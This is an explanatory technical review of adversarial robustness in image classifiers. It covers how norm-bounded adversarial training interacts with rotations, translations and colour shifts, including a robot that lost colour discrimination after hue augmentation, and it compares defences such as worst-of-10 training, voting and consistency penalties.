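Norm-bounded training can make a model keep its answer when a change to the image alters the correct label. Suppose the smallest pixel change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.3. A model that answers "3" for every image within 0.4 of that 3 will be wrong about the 5. Lowering the limit below 0.3 avoids the problem but excludes many larger changes that people would consider harmless. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, the change that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple had an ℓ2 norm of 19, and random noise of the same norm was invisible.

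Researchers looked for small changes to MNIST images that would turn one digit into another. A program started from the closest training image of a different digit, after small rotations and shifts to line the two up. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

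The norm-robust models did worse on these images than an ordinary network. Among the images with a budget of 0.3 that had changed people's answers, the ordinary network matched those answers 33% of the time, while a model adversarially trained with that budget never matched them. Another model, proven to have at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4, matched people's answers on 63% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it measures accuracy against the digit's original label, which was no longer the right one.

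*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that norm-robust classifiers were more vulnerable to this kind of change. A follow-up, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), found that an earlier program for making such images often labelled them unreliably, and used human labels instead. Tramèr and colleagues' comparisons also use human labels, so this problem doesn't undermine them.

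A budget of 0.4 is nearly 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the MNIST figures can't be applied to colour photographs. But Bartoldson and colleagues found that even a change of 8/255 can erase the object in a colour photograph.

### A robot that stopped telling colours apart

Training on colour shifts can cause the same error. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, a coloured spotlight tuned to do the most harm cut the success rate of one such model, SmolVLA, to zero. The obvious defence was to train the model on randomly recoloured images, with hue shifts of up to 180° in either direction and large changes in saturation and brightness.

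The retrained model had learned to do without colour. On one set of simulated tasks, it succeeded 93.2% of the time under the spotlight, 90.5% on greyscale images and 89.8% on normal colour ones. The original model's success rate fell from 89.4% on normal colour images to 10.0% on greyscale ones.

Watanabe and colleagues then gave a real robot arm a task that needs colour, picking up either a red or a blue ball as instructed. They also tried a remedy, ChromaGuard, which keeps the wide changes in saturation and brightness but does not change hue. They tested each version 80 times in normal light and 80 times under the spotlight.

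| Training images | Success in normal light | Failures from taking the wrong ball | Success under the spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 78.8% | 2 | 21.3% |
| All hues | 48.8% | 37 | 37.5% |
| Hue unchanged (ChromaGuard) | 95.0% | 0 | 88.8% |

The wrong-ball counts are for normal light. After training on all hues, the robot succeeded 39 times and took the wrong ball 37 times, about the same as choosing at random. This happened because many of its training examples had the wrong colour word. A hue shift of 120° turns a red ball green and one of 240° turns it blue, but the word "red" stays in the instruction.

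Fixing hue did not hurt performance on a task where colour didn't matter. Under the spotlight, both defences succeeded 67.5% of the time on that task, compared with 0% for the original model. ChromaGuard also helped the robot tell red from pink, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness. In normal light, it succeeded in 82.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 65.0% for the original model. Under the spotlight, ChromaGuard's success rate was 72.5%, and every failure came from taking the wrong colour.

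The remedy did less for a second model, π0.5. Success in normal light rose only from 47.5% to 51.3%, which is within the margin of error, and every remaining failure involved the wrong ball. Leaving hue alone can preserve a model's ability to use colour but doesn't give it that ability, and the original π0.5 already confused the colours often. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its earlier training is the cause.

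The colour-blind robot would have got an excellent score on a worst-case hue test for the first task. The damage only appears in a task where the right answer depends on colour.

### Setting the range class by class

A single range for all categories will be too wide for some and needlessly narrow for others. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as classifying images perfectly. With such a distance, a program could classify any new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image. Testers therefore have to ask people whether a changed image keeps its label.

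They can start by looking through the list of categories for pairs that the transformation could turn into each other. Data such as Keha and colleagues' can suggest where to look, by helping to separate objects with a typical colour, such as limes, from those that can be any colour, such as books. But a strong colour association isn't enough to rule out a hue shift, because a blue tomato is still a tomato if no other category on the list fits it better. The following ranges are starting points to check in a survey, not measured limits.

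| Task | Image | What would change the label | Range to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects | a book | no hue shift | all hues |
| Naming objects | a traffic light | no hue shift | all hues |
| Reading traffic signals | a red lamp | a shift towards amber or green | hue within 10° |
| Sorting lemons and limes | a lemon | a shift towards green | hue within 10° |
| Reading digits | a 6 | half a turn | rotation within 30° |

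The survey should show people images from across each range, without the originals, and ask them to choose a category. Burgert and colleagues' experiment is a good model. Each participant saw only one version of a picture and chose from an alphabetical list of names, with a "not clear" button for images they couldn't recognise. An earlier experiment by other researchers used outline icons of the objects as buttons, which may have led people to judge by shape. Testers can then keep the part of the range where a large majority, say 95%, still choose the original label. If the test combines several changes, people need to see the combinations too, because they may recognise an object after either a hue shift or a loss of brightness but not after both.

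The survey also shows the highest score a model should get. If 8% of the test images lose their original label somewhere in the range, a classifier that always matches people's labels will have a worst-case accuracy of 92%. A higher score suggests that the model is insensitive to changes that people consider important. The same problem affects *ColorBench* (2025), which counts a vision-language model as robust on an image only if it answers the same question correctly for the original and every recoloured version. That rule works for "How many apples are there?" but not for "Which apple is ripe?" if the recolouring changes the apples' colour.

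Images beyond the limit are still useful if they get new labels. A lemon that most people now call a lime can go into a separate test, which the model passes only if it changes its answer.

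## Whether robustness to pixel noise carries over to rotations and colour shifts

There is a reasonable argument that adversarial training against pixel noise should also protect models against rotations and colour shifts. An ordinary network can classify an image by adding up thousands of faint pixel patterns, and a norm-bounded attack fools it by reversing them. A norm-robust model has to rely on stronger evidence, such as the outline of a truck, which is still there when the image is rotated or its colours change.

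Robustness to pixel noise may not carry over to rotations and colour shifts, because norm-bounded adversarial training covers only the norm ball, and almost every rotated or recoloured picture lies outside it. This training also lowers clean accuracy, and if a model only just classifies the original picture correctly, a smaller change may be enough to make it wrong.

### Comparing models that start from different accuracies

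The cost in clean accuracy complicates any comparison. When Hsiung and colleagues ran their five-transformation attack, without pixel noise, on two ImageNet models, the standard model fell from 76.1% to 20.6% and the norm-robust one from 62.4% to 9.0%. The norm-robust model lost 53.4 points and the standard model 55.5, which makes the norm-robust model look slightly sturdier. But it had fewer correct answers to lose. The attack success rate allows for this by counting only images that the model got right at the start:

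$$\frac{62.4-9.0}{62.4}=85.6\%\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{76.1-20.6}{76.1}=72.9\%$$

The norm-robust model is clearly worse by success rate. This measure is also imperfect, because the two models start with different sets of correctly classified images. But the norm-robust model's set is smaller and probably leaves out many of the difficult ones, which should, if anything, make that model look better.

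The table gives the main comparisons. Its first two rows come from the grid search by Engstrom and colleagues, the third from the 1,000 random colour shifts of Hosseini and Poovendran, and the last two from the tests by Hsiung and colleagues that used the learned order.

| Test | Standard: clean to worst-case | Norm-robust: clean to worst-case | Success rate, standard | Success rate, norm-robust |
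|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation and translation | 99.31% to 26.02% | 98.65% to 1.20% | 73.8% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation and translation | 92.62% to 2.80% | 80.21% to 6.02% | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10, hue and saturation | 93.6% to 5.7% | 87.3% to 8.4% | 93.9% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, five transformations | 95.2% to 44.2% | 87.0% to 21.3% | 53.6% | 75.5% |
| ImageNet, five transformations | 76.1% to 20.6% | 62.4% to 9.0% | 72.9% | 85.6% |

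Training against norm-bounded attacks gave no useful protection in any of these tests. In the two where the norm-robust model did better, the search still made it misclassify more than 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Its small lead in the hue and saturation test may not come from the training, since Hosseini and Poovendran compared a VGG16 with a norm-robust network of a different design.

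### Rotation and translation

Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to pixel noise as largely orthogonal to robustness to rotations and translations, meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Their CIFAR-10 results fit that description well. With rotations alone, the grid search turned 73.3% of the standard model's correct answers into errors, compared with 73.8% for the norm-robust model. With translations alone, the figures were 28.6% and 26.4%.

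On MNIST, norm training made the model much more vulnerable to translation but had little effect on its vulnerability to rotation. Shifting the digits by up to three pixels caused errors on 9.6% of the images the standard model had classified correctly, compared with 65.4% for the norm-robust model. For rotations alone, the figures were 28.5% and 27.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, help to explain why MNIST robustness transfers so poorly. They found that the first layer of a norm-robust MNIST network had learned thresholds. Most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black, so a filter that ignores any value below 0.3 blocks noise of up to 0.3 on all of them. This filtering doesn't require the network to represent digit shapes any better, and it doesn't help when a digit has moved. However, it doesn't explain why the norm-robust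 network handles moved digits *worse* than an ordinary one.

### How the search affects the comparison

The choice of search can reverse the result. When Engstrom and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models with a grid search, the norm-robust model was slightly more accurate than the standard one. Their less thorough gradient search left the standard model with 62.69% accuracy and the norm-robust model with only 33.24%. On its own, that result would suggest that norm training makes a model far more vulnerable to rotations and translations. The gradient search evidently worked better on the norm-robust model, perhaps because that model's loss changes more smoothly.

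On MNIST, the error is in the opposite direction. Gradient search gave the two models similar accuracy, 79.84% and 81.23%, and so missed the norm-robust model's drop to 1.20%.

Hsiung and colleagues also searched with gradients to get the five-transformation results. If their search also works better on norm-robust models, it exaggerates the gap between 72.9% and 85.6%. The separate results for each transformation give some idea of how much of the gap is real. The table shows success rates for ResNet-50 models.

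| Transformation | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, norm-robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, norm-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 14.4% | 19.3% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Saturation | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 6.7% |
| Rotation up to 10° | 8.0% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 3.3% | 11.7% | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Contrast | 1.6% | 8.4% | 5.9% | 10.8% |

The norm-robust model does worse in all ten comparisons. The hue gaps are only about five points and could easily come from the search, which misses many harmful hues. The search is a less likely explanation for the brightness and contrast gaps. Each of these settings is a single number with a narrow range, and a small change in it changes the picture only slightly, so ten gradient steps should cover the range fairly well. The brightness gap was larger still on CIFAR-10, where success rates were between 17% and 20% for three norm-robust WideResNets,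 against 5.3% for the standard WideResNet.

Norm training probably causes this weakness directly, by making a network ignore small differences between pixels. Lowering the contrast by 30% shrinks every difference in the picture by 30%, so some become too small for the network to use. This would also explain why the weakness appears on SVHN, a house-number dataset where colour hardly matters. There the five-transformation attack succeeded on 28.0% of the images the standard model had classified correctly and 61.6% of those the norm-robust model had.

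### The CARBEN leaderboard

In 2022, Hsiung and colleagues set up a public leaderboard as part of *CARBEN*, their online benchmark. It ranks models by their accuracy against an attack that combines all five transformations with pixel noise. These were the top three for each dataset.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Five transformations | Five and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-10, trained on all six changes | 85.37% | 41.92% | 70.33% | 21.70% |
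| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34-20, norm-robust | 85.64% | 56.85% | 22.21% | 6.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-70-16, norm-robust | 88.74% | 66.10% | 17.37% | 4.88% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained on all six changes | 59.96% | 20.94% | 36.21% | 11.65% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, norm-robust | 62.42% | 28.94% | 8.95% | 3.13% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2, norm-robust | 68.41% | 38.14% | 9.82% | 1.26% |

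The CIFAR-10 model with 66.10% accuracy under AutoAttack has 17.37% under the five transformations, while the model with 41.92% under AutoAttack has 70.33%. The second model was trained on those five transformations, so its 70.33% mostly reflects that training. The comparison therefore does not show that pixel robustness makes a model much worse at everything else.

It is better to compare the norm-robust models with each other. On CIFAR-10, the larger model scores nine points higher than the smaller one under AutoAttack but five points lower under the transformations. On ImageNet, the WideResNet also scores nine points higher under AutoAttack, but the transformations succeed on 86% of the images that each model classifies correctly. So in these two pairs, at least, a large improvement under AutoAttack brought no improvement under the transformations.

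Hsiung and colleagues also ranked the top ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under AutoAttack and under their own attack, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Their two papers label the results differently. According to the *CARBEN* paper, the correlation with AutoAttack is 0.16 for the five transformations and 0.38 for the full attack with noise. In the main paper, 0.16 is the correlation between the random-order and learned-order versions of their own attack, while AutoAttack has a correlation of 0.36 with the random order and 0.38 with the learned order.

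The 0.38 could be the same comparison in both papers, but the two descriptions of 0.16 can't both be right. The discrepancy matters little, because ten models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. A result of 0.38 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8. The ten models were also all near the top of the AutoAttack ranking, and picking models with similar scores tends to weaken a correlation. These results are only a reason not to assume that the rankings agree.

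### A case where the two must conflict

Tramèr and Boneh asked whether one model could be robust to both kinds of change, and proved that in a simple artificial task it can't. Each "image" has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, one strong pixel *x*₀ and *d* weak pixels:

$$x_0\sim\mathcal N\!\left(y,\tfrac{1}{\alpha^2}\right)\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1)\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

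The notation 𝒩(*m*, *v*) means a bell-shaped distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*. If α = 2 and *d* = 10,000, then η = 0.02. The strong pixel has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time. A single weak pixel is almost useless for predicting the label, since its mean is only 0.02 from zero. But the sum of all 10,000 weak pixels has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is also right 97.7% of the time.

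With pixel noise of 2η, or 0.04, the attack shifts every weak pixel by 0.04 towards the wrong label. This moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, so a classifier that uses the sum is wrong 97.7% of the time. A change of 0.04 barely affects the strong pixel, so a norm-robust classifier has to use that pixel.

A rotation or translation has the opposite effect, disrupting the strong pixel but not the weak ones. It can move the strong pixel to any of *N* positions, for example 49 if the image can shift by up to three pixels in each direction. Rearranging the weak pixels changes nothing because they all follow the same distribution. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel being in its usual position uses a weak one instead, and its accuracy falls to roughly chance. Searching for the strong pixel doesn't help much, because values near 1 are common among weak pixels with a standard deviation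 of 1.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that this dilemma has no clever way out. For any classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least

$$\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

where the last term shrinks as the number of positions grows. Always answering +1 gives an error rate of one half, so no classifier can do much better than that.

The comparison with photographs is weak because a real object covers many neighbouring pixels that move together, so a small shift doesn't hide it in the background. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such simple distributions don't necessarily show what is inevitable in practice.

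Their experiments suggest a much milder conflict. On CIFAR-10, with noise limited to 4/255, a norm-robust model kept 71.0% accuracy under noise but only about 9% under rotations and translations. A model trained on rotations and translations kept about 83% under those and 0% under noise. A third model, trained on whichever change was worse for each image, kept 65.7% when the attacker could choose either, compared with at most 71.0% if there were no conflict. On MNIST, the equivalent model kept 83.8%, compared with at most 91.4%. A loss of five to eight points matters, but it is far smaller than the drop to guessing that the theorem predicts.

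Some of that loss may come from the training method. A rotated CIFAR-10 picture has black corners, so a program could check for them and send each picture to the specialised model that suits it. This would give the best possible average over the two tests. Tramèr and Boneh note that their jointly trained model did not learn anything equivalent.

### Does robustness to movement weaken robustness to noise?

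Conversely, robustness to movement might make a model weaker against noise. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies classifiers whose answer stays the same when an image slides sideways and the pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other.

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If sliding the image must never change the total, every pixel needs the same weight, so the classifier can respond only to average brightness. Suppose it has to tell a white dot from a black dot on a mid-grey image of 32 by 32 pixels. The dot differs from mid-grey by 0.5, which shifts the average by only 0.5/1,024, or about 0.0005, so changing every pixel by just over that amount reverses the answer. If the classifier could use the dot's position, reversing the answer would take a change of 0.5 in that pixel. Neural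 networks aren't linear in general, but Singla and colleagues showed that very wide networks draw the same kind of linear boundary in some simple cases.

In 2021, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues proved a quantitative trade-off between robustness to pixel noise and robustness to rotations and translations in a simple statistical setting. Their paper, *Can we have it all?*, also tests networks designed or trained to handle such movements. Training on larger rotations made the networks more vulnerable to pixel noise, and adversarial training against larger pixel noise made them less robust to rotations. The rotations and translations were random rather than worst-case, so the result concerns average robustness to movement. The paper proposes improving both kinds of robustness together by training on gradually harder changes of each kind.

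*Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) suggests the opposite. It tests networks with rotation-equivariant layers, which apply each learned filter in several orientations so that rotating the image also rotates the layer's output. Some of the networks treat changes of scale in the same way. Without adversarial training, these networks were clearly more accurate under adversarial attack than ordinary convolutional networks, and the best design combined rotation and scale.

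These findings can all be true. Building a symmetry into a network restricts the functions it can learn, which may remove fragile patterns or useful evidence, depending on the task. Ordinary networks without adversarial training also have almost no robustness to noise, so they can improve a lot before any trade-off has to appear.

### Damage from noise and transformations together

Engstrom and colleagues added PGD noise to rotated and translated images and found that the drops in accuracy roughly add up. If noise alone lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and rotation alone lowers it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. If the same fragile images failed under both kinds of change, the combined attack would do little more damage than the stronger one alone.

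Noise alone reduces standard models' accuracy to zero, but Hsiung and colleagues' results for a norm-robust ImageNet model allow a rough check. Noise alone made that model misclassify 46.3% of the images it had classified correctly.

| Transformation | Success rate alone | Sum with noise alone | Transformation followed by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 39.9% | 86.2% | 72.3% |
| Saturation | 6.7% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
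| Rotation | 19.9% | 66.2% | 60.6% |
| Brightness | 14.6% | 60.9% | 56.5% |
| Contrast | 10.8% | 57.1% | 58.2% |

For four of the five combinations, the failure rate is slightly below the sum of the two separate failure rates, as it must be if some images fail under each change alone and are counted twice. Hue falls furthest below the sum because both of its separate rates are high, so more images are counted twice. Contrast slightly exceeds the sum, so a few images probably resisted each change alone but failed under both together. Because the searches differed in length, gaps of a point or two are meaningless.

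Combining rotation with pixel noise can lower accuracy more than either attack alone, even when the attacker can't use the full allowance of both. Tramèr and Boneh tested attacks that split one allowance between the two, for example half the rotation range and half the noise budget. On their jointly trained CIFAR-10 model, accuracy fell from 65.7% against the worse of the two separate attacks to 56.0% against the mixture. On MNIST, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

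Mixing two kinds of pixel noise did much less damage, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0% on a CIFAR-10 model trained against both. The paper's theory explains the difference. In a linear classifier, combining half of each noise does at most the average of the damage each does at full strength, so the attacker does at least as well using only the stronger one. The damage from movement doesn't shrink in proportion to the distance moved. In the artificial task, a short move hides the strong pixel almost as well as a long one, which leaves most of the allowance for noise.

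### Attacks that the model never met in training

Training against norm-bounded attacks does help against some other changes. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, later expanded with newer models) presents ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a model must not have trained on. Its main score is the average accuracy under eight of these attacks. The table compares a standard ResNet-50 with one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5.

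| Attack | What it does to the picture | Standard | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | overlays wavy rings | 6.3% | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Glitch | greys the picture and shifts its colour channels in bands | 0.4% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| JPEG | alters the compressed form of the picture | 0.0% | 6.9% | 39.7% |
| Gabor | covers it with patterned noise | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Kaleidoscope | overlays coloured polygons | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
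| Pixel | averages the colours within blocks | 0.3% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| Elastic | warps the picture smoothly | 4.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| Snow | adds snowflakes | 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Average | | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% |

Both norm-trained models beat the standard one on every attack, although their clean accuracy is about 20 points lower. So robustness to pixel noise can carry over to changes outside the norm ball.

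But none of the eight attacks is a rotation or a uniform change of hue. They all use gradients to adjust many numbers at once, such as the brightness of each snowflake or the displacement of each point in the picture. Norm training protects against damage that builds up from many small, separately chosen changes, whereas a rotation has only one parameter to choose, the angle. This would explain why norm training helps against elastic warping but not against rotation, though both move pixels around. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, for instance by increasing the number of free parameters from one to thousands.

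The benchmark also shows that models can gain this kind of robustness without norm training. ConvNeXt-V2-large, an ordinary convolutional network with modern training, scored 19.2% on the benchmark and 0.0% under pixel noise of 4/255. DINOv2, trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, scored 27.7%, slightly above the 25.8% of the best norm-robust model in the comparison, a vision transformer. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are correlated but distinct.

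### Larger and newer models

Scale might change these results, since most of the models above are small by current standards. Zimmerli and colleagues have the widest data on this, from 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Averaged over their six groups of tests, the attack success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models usually train on more data, though, and when the researchers separated the two effects, the drop was about half a point for data and 12.5 points for size. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest average success rate, 10.3%.

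These results are encouraging for large models in general, but they aren't direct evidence about adversarial training against pixel noise, because none of the 36 models had it. The colour tests gave each image one random change of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, without searching for the worst one, and rotation wasn't tested separately.

In one of their smaller experiments, which is closer to the question, Zimmerli and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks became robust to patterns with new shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours, even though those images differed from the training images in little else.

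The strongest norm-robust models of 2024 and 2025 might behave differently from the ones in these studies. They are larger and were trained on far more images. Some have also closed most of the gap in clean accuracy, and that gap was one reason to expect norm-robust models to do badly on other tests. No full search over rotations or hues appears to be public for any of these newer models. Many of them are free to download from RobustBench, and the search would take little computing power compared with training them.

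## Training and test-time methods that raise worst-case accuracy

Training a model against pixel noise does little to protect it from rotations and colour shifts, so researchers have also trained models on rotated and recoloured images. How much this helps depends largely on how the training program chooses those images. Other methods leave the trained model unchanged and either combine its predictions for several versions of each new image or straighten the image first.

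### Random augmentation and worst-of-10 training

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, so that the network learns from many versions of each. Engstrom and colleagues gave every training image a new random rotation and shift in position each time they used it, within the same ranges as their attack. They also tried worst-of-10 training, which draws ten random transformations of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

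A normal training step takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A worst-of-10 step takes ten forward passes and one backward pass, so training takes about six times as long. Searching all 775 grid points at every step would make training take hundreds of times as long.

In the table, "grid" is always accuracy under the search over rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10%.

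| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | ImageNet clean | ImageNet random | ImageNet grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 63.39% | 31.42% |
| Random, up to 30° | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 68.60% | 32.90% |
| Random, up to 40° | 88.83% | 61.69% | 66.19% | 67.58% | 33.86% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 30° | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 73.19% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 40° | 91.00% | 71.15% | 74.64% | 71.36% | 50.23% |

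Random augmentation raised grid accuracy from 26.02% to 95.79% on MNIST and by 56 points on CIFAR-10, but by only 1.5 points on ImageNet.

The gain can be this small because random augmentation lowers the average loss over all transformations, while worst-case accuracy depends only on the worst one. Suppose a network misclassifies a photograph at 16 of the 775 grid points, and training cuts that to 8. The network's random accuracy on that photograph rises from about 98% to 99%, but the grid search still finds an error.

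Random draws also seldom include the harmful transformations. If 1% of transformations fool the network on an image, training with one random draw per epoch will use a harmful one for that image about once in 100 epochs. Worst-of-10 training will draw at least one in about ten of those epochs, and will usually train on it because its loss is high.

The ImageNet comparison may exaggerate the difference between random augmentation and worst-of-10 training. Random augmentation lowered the model's clean accuracy by ten points, while worst-of-10 training did not lower it, even though it uses harder images. The randomly augmented model's accuracy under translations alone also fell, from 60.42% to 45.72%, close to the 45.17% of a model trained without the usual random crops. Of the two models, only the worst-of-10 model seems to have been trained with standard cropping. If so, part of the 20-point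 gap between them comes from cropping. Attack success rates, which account for the lost clean accuracy, fell modestly from 58.6% for the standard model to 50.1% after random augmentation, and to 30.7% after worst-of-10 training.

The gains also depend on what fills the empty corners of a rotated image. A CIFAR-10 model trained with black-corner augmentation kept 59.87% accuracy in a grid search with black corners, but only 40.55% when the search used mirrored borders. A model trained with mirrored-border augmentation scored 53.95% on mirrored borders and 41.46% on black corners. Alternating between the two fillings during training gave 56.95% on black corners and 52.60% on mirrored borders. The networks had evidently adapted to the fillings used in training as well as to rotation, so a fair test should include a filling that the training did not use.

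### Voting over several versions

A model that fails at a few scattered angles will often be right at nearby ones. Engstrom and colleagues used this at test time by applying several small random transformations to each image, with rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5% of the image size, and taking the most common answer. Voting needs no retraining, but it multiplies the computation for each answer by the number of votes.

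If only two categories are in contention and each of *n* votes is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j>n/2}\binom{n}{j}\,q^{\,j}(1-q)^{n-j}$$

If a model classifies each slightly rotated copy of an image correctly with probability *q*, independently of the other copies, a majority vote over nine copies is correct with probability 0.90 when *q* is 0.7, but 0.27 when *q* is 0.4. Voting therefore helps on images that the model usually gets right when they are slightly rotated, and hurts on images that it usually gets wrong. Real votes are not independent, so the actual effect is smaller.

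| Training | CIFAR-10 clean, with voting | CIFAR-10 grid, with voting | ImageNet clean, with voting | ImageNet grid, with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.37% | 7.85% | 73.19% | 40.21% |
| Random, up to 40° | 92.50% | 76.54% | 71.46% | 46.98% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 30° | 93.38% | 77.33% | 74.92% | 56.45% |
| Worst-of-10, up to 40° | 93.40% | 81.52% | 73.38% | 56.23% |

The standard CIFAR-10 model does badly on rotated images, and voting cut its clean accuracy by 12 points. But voting improved both clean and grid accuracy for the trained CIFAR-10 models. The best ImageNet result, 56.45%, came from combining voting with worst-of-10 training.

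Models trained on rotations of up to 40° gained more from voting than those trained on rotations of up to 30°. This is probably because an attacker can rotate an image by 30° before the voting step rotates it by up to 15° more, so the model must classify some images rotated by as much as 45°.

Random voting also makes the worst case harder to measure, because the same image can get different answers on different runs. An attacker who keeps resubmitting a borderline image will eventually get a set of votes that misclassifies it. Using the same set of small transformations every time would remove this problem and meet RobustBench's requirement that a model's outputs be deterministic.

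### Penalties for inconsistent answers

Augmentation and worst-of-10 training ask only that the network give the right label to a changed image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, also penalised the network when its probabilities for the original and changed images differed. In one version, the program minimises

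$$L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\sum_c p_c(x')\,\ln\frac{p_c(x')}{p_c(x)}$$

Here *x*′ is the changed image, *p*꜀ is the probability that the network gives to category *c*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the network gives an upright cat probabilities of 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the rotated cat 0.6 and 0.4. The network classifies both images correctly, but the penalty is still 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, so training pushes the two sets of probabilities closer together.

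Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the house-number dataset, using the same 775-point grid. They also tested G-ResNet44, a network with rotation built into its design. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 grid | SVHN clean | SVHN grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
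| ResNet-32, random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| ResNet-32, random augmentation and KL penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
| ResNet-32, worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| ResNet-32, worst-of-10 and KL penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |
| G-ResNet44, standard | 93.39% | 16.85% | 96.07% | 25.12% |
| G-ResNet44, random augmentation | 93.08% | 71.64% | 95.05% | 84.90% |

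Training with the penalty on a single random transformation per image gave slightly higher grid accuracy than worst-of-10 training without the penalty, and used a fraction of the computation. Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. Drawing 20 transformations instead of 10 improved accuracy little further and took about three times as long.

The search was thorough enough for these figures to be credible, since a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly where the researchers tried it. However, they chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images, which favours the penalised models, though probably only a little, because a wide range of λ values beat training without a penalty.

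Gradient search is a poor way to find the worst rotation, but it was useful for training. With a related penalty on the squared difference between the network's scores, five gradient steps per image gave 77.80% grid accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.90% for worst-of-10. Training benefits from a steady supply of fairly hard images even if they aren't the hardest, but a test that misses the hardest image overstates worst-case accuracy.

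### Does robustness to rotation cost clean accuracy?

Yang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, making a model robust to a transformation need not lower its clean accuracy. The proof assumes that images divide into separate families, each made up of the transformed versions of one picture, and that all images in a family have the same correct label. A model can therefore give the same answer for every image in a family without losing accuracy.

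Norm balls don't divide images in this way, because they overlap. If image B is within the budget of A, and C is within the budget of B, C may still be outside the budget of A. A chain of overlapping balls can therefore connect pictures of different things. A limited range of rotations doesn't quite fit the assumption either. If the limit is 30°, a photograph already tilted by 20° can be rotated to 50°, which is outside the range of the upright version.

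The SVHN results are consistent with the theorem, since worst-of-10 training with the KL penalty raised clean accuracy from 95.48% to 96.13%. House numbers often appear at a tilt in ordinary photographs, so learning to ignore tilt helps on unchanged test images too. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

### Networks built to respect rotation

Another approach is to design the network to handle rotation without having to learn it. G-ResNet44 applies each filter at four orientations 90° apart, and in mirror image. This symmetry covers quarter turns but not the smaller rotations in the test, so its grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 16.85% after standard training.

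Training G-ResNet44 on random rotations raised its worst-case accuracy to 71.64%, compared with 58.29% for an ordinary ResNet-32 with the same augmentation. This suggests that G-ResNet44's design helps, but a ResNet-32 trained with the KL penalty did slightly better.

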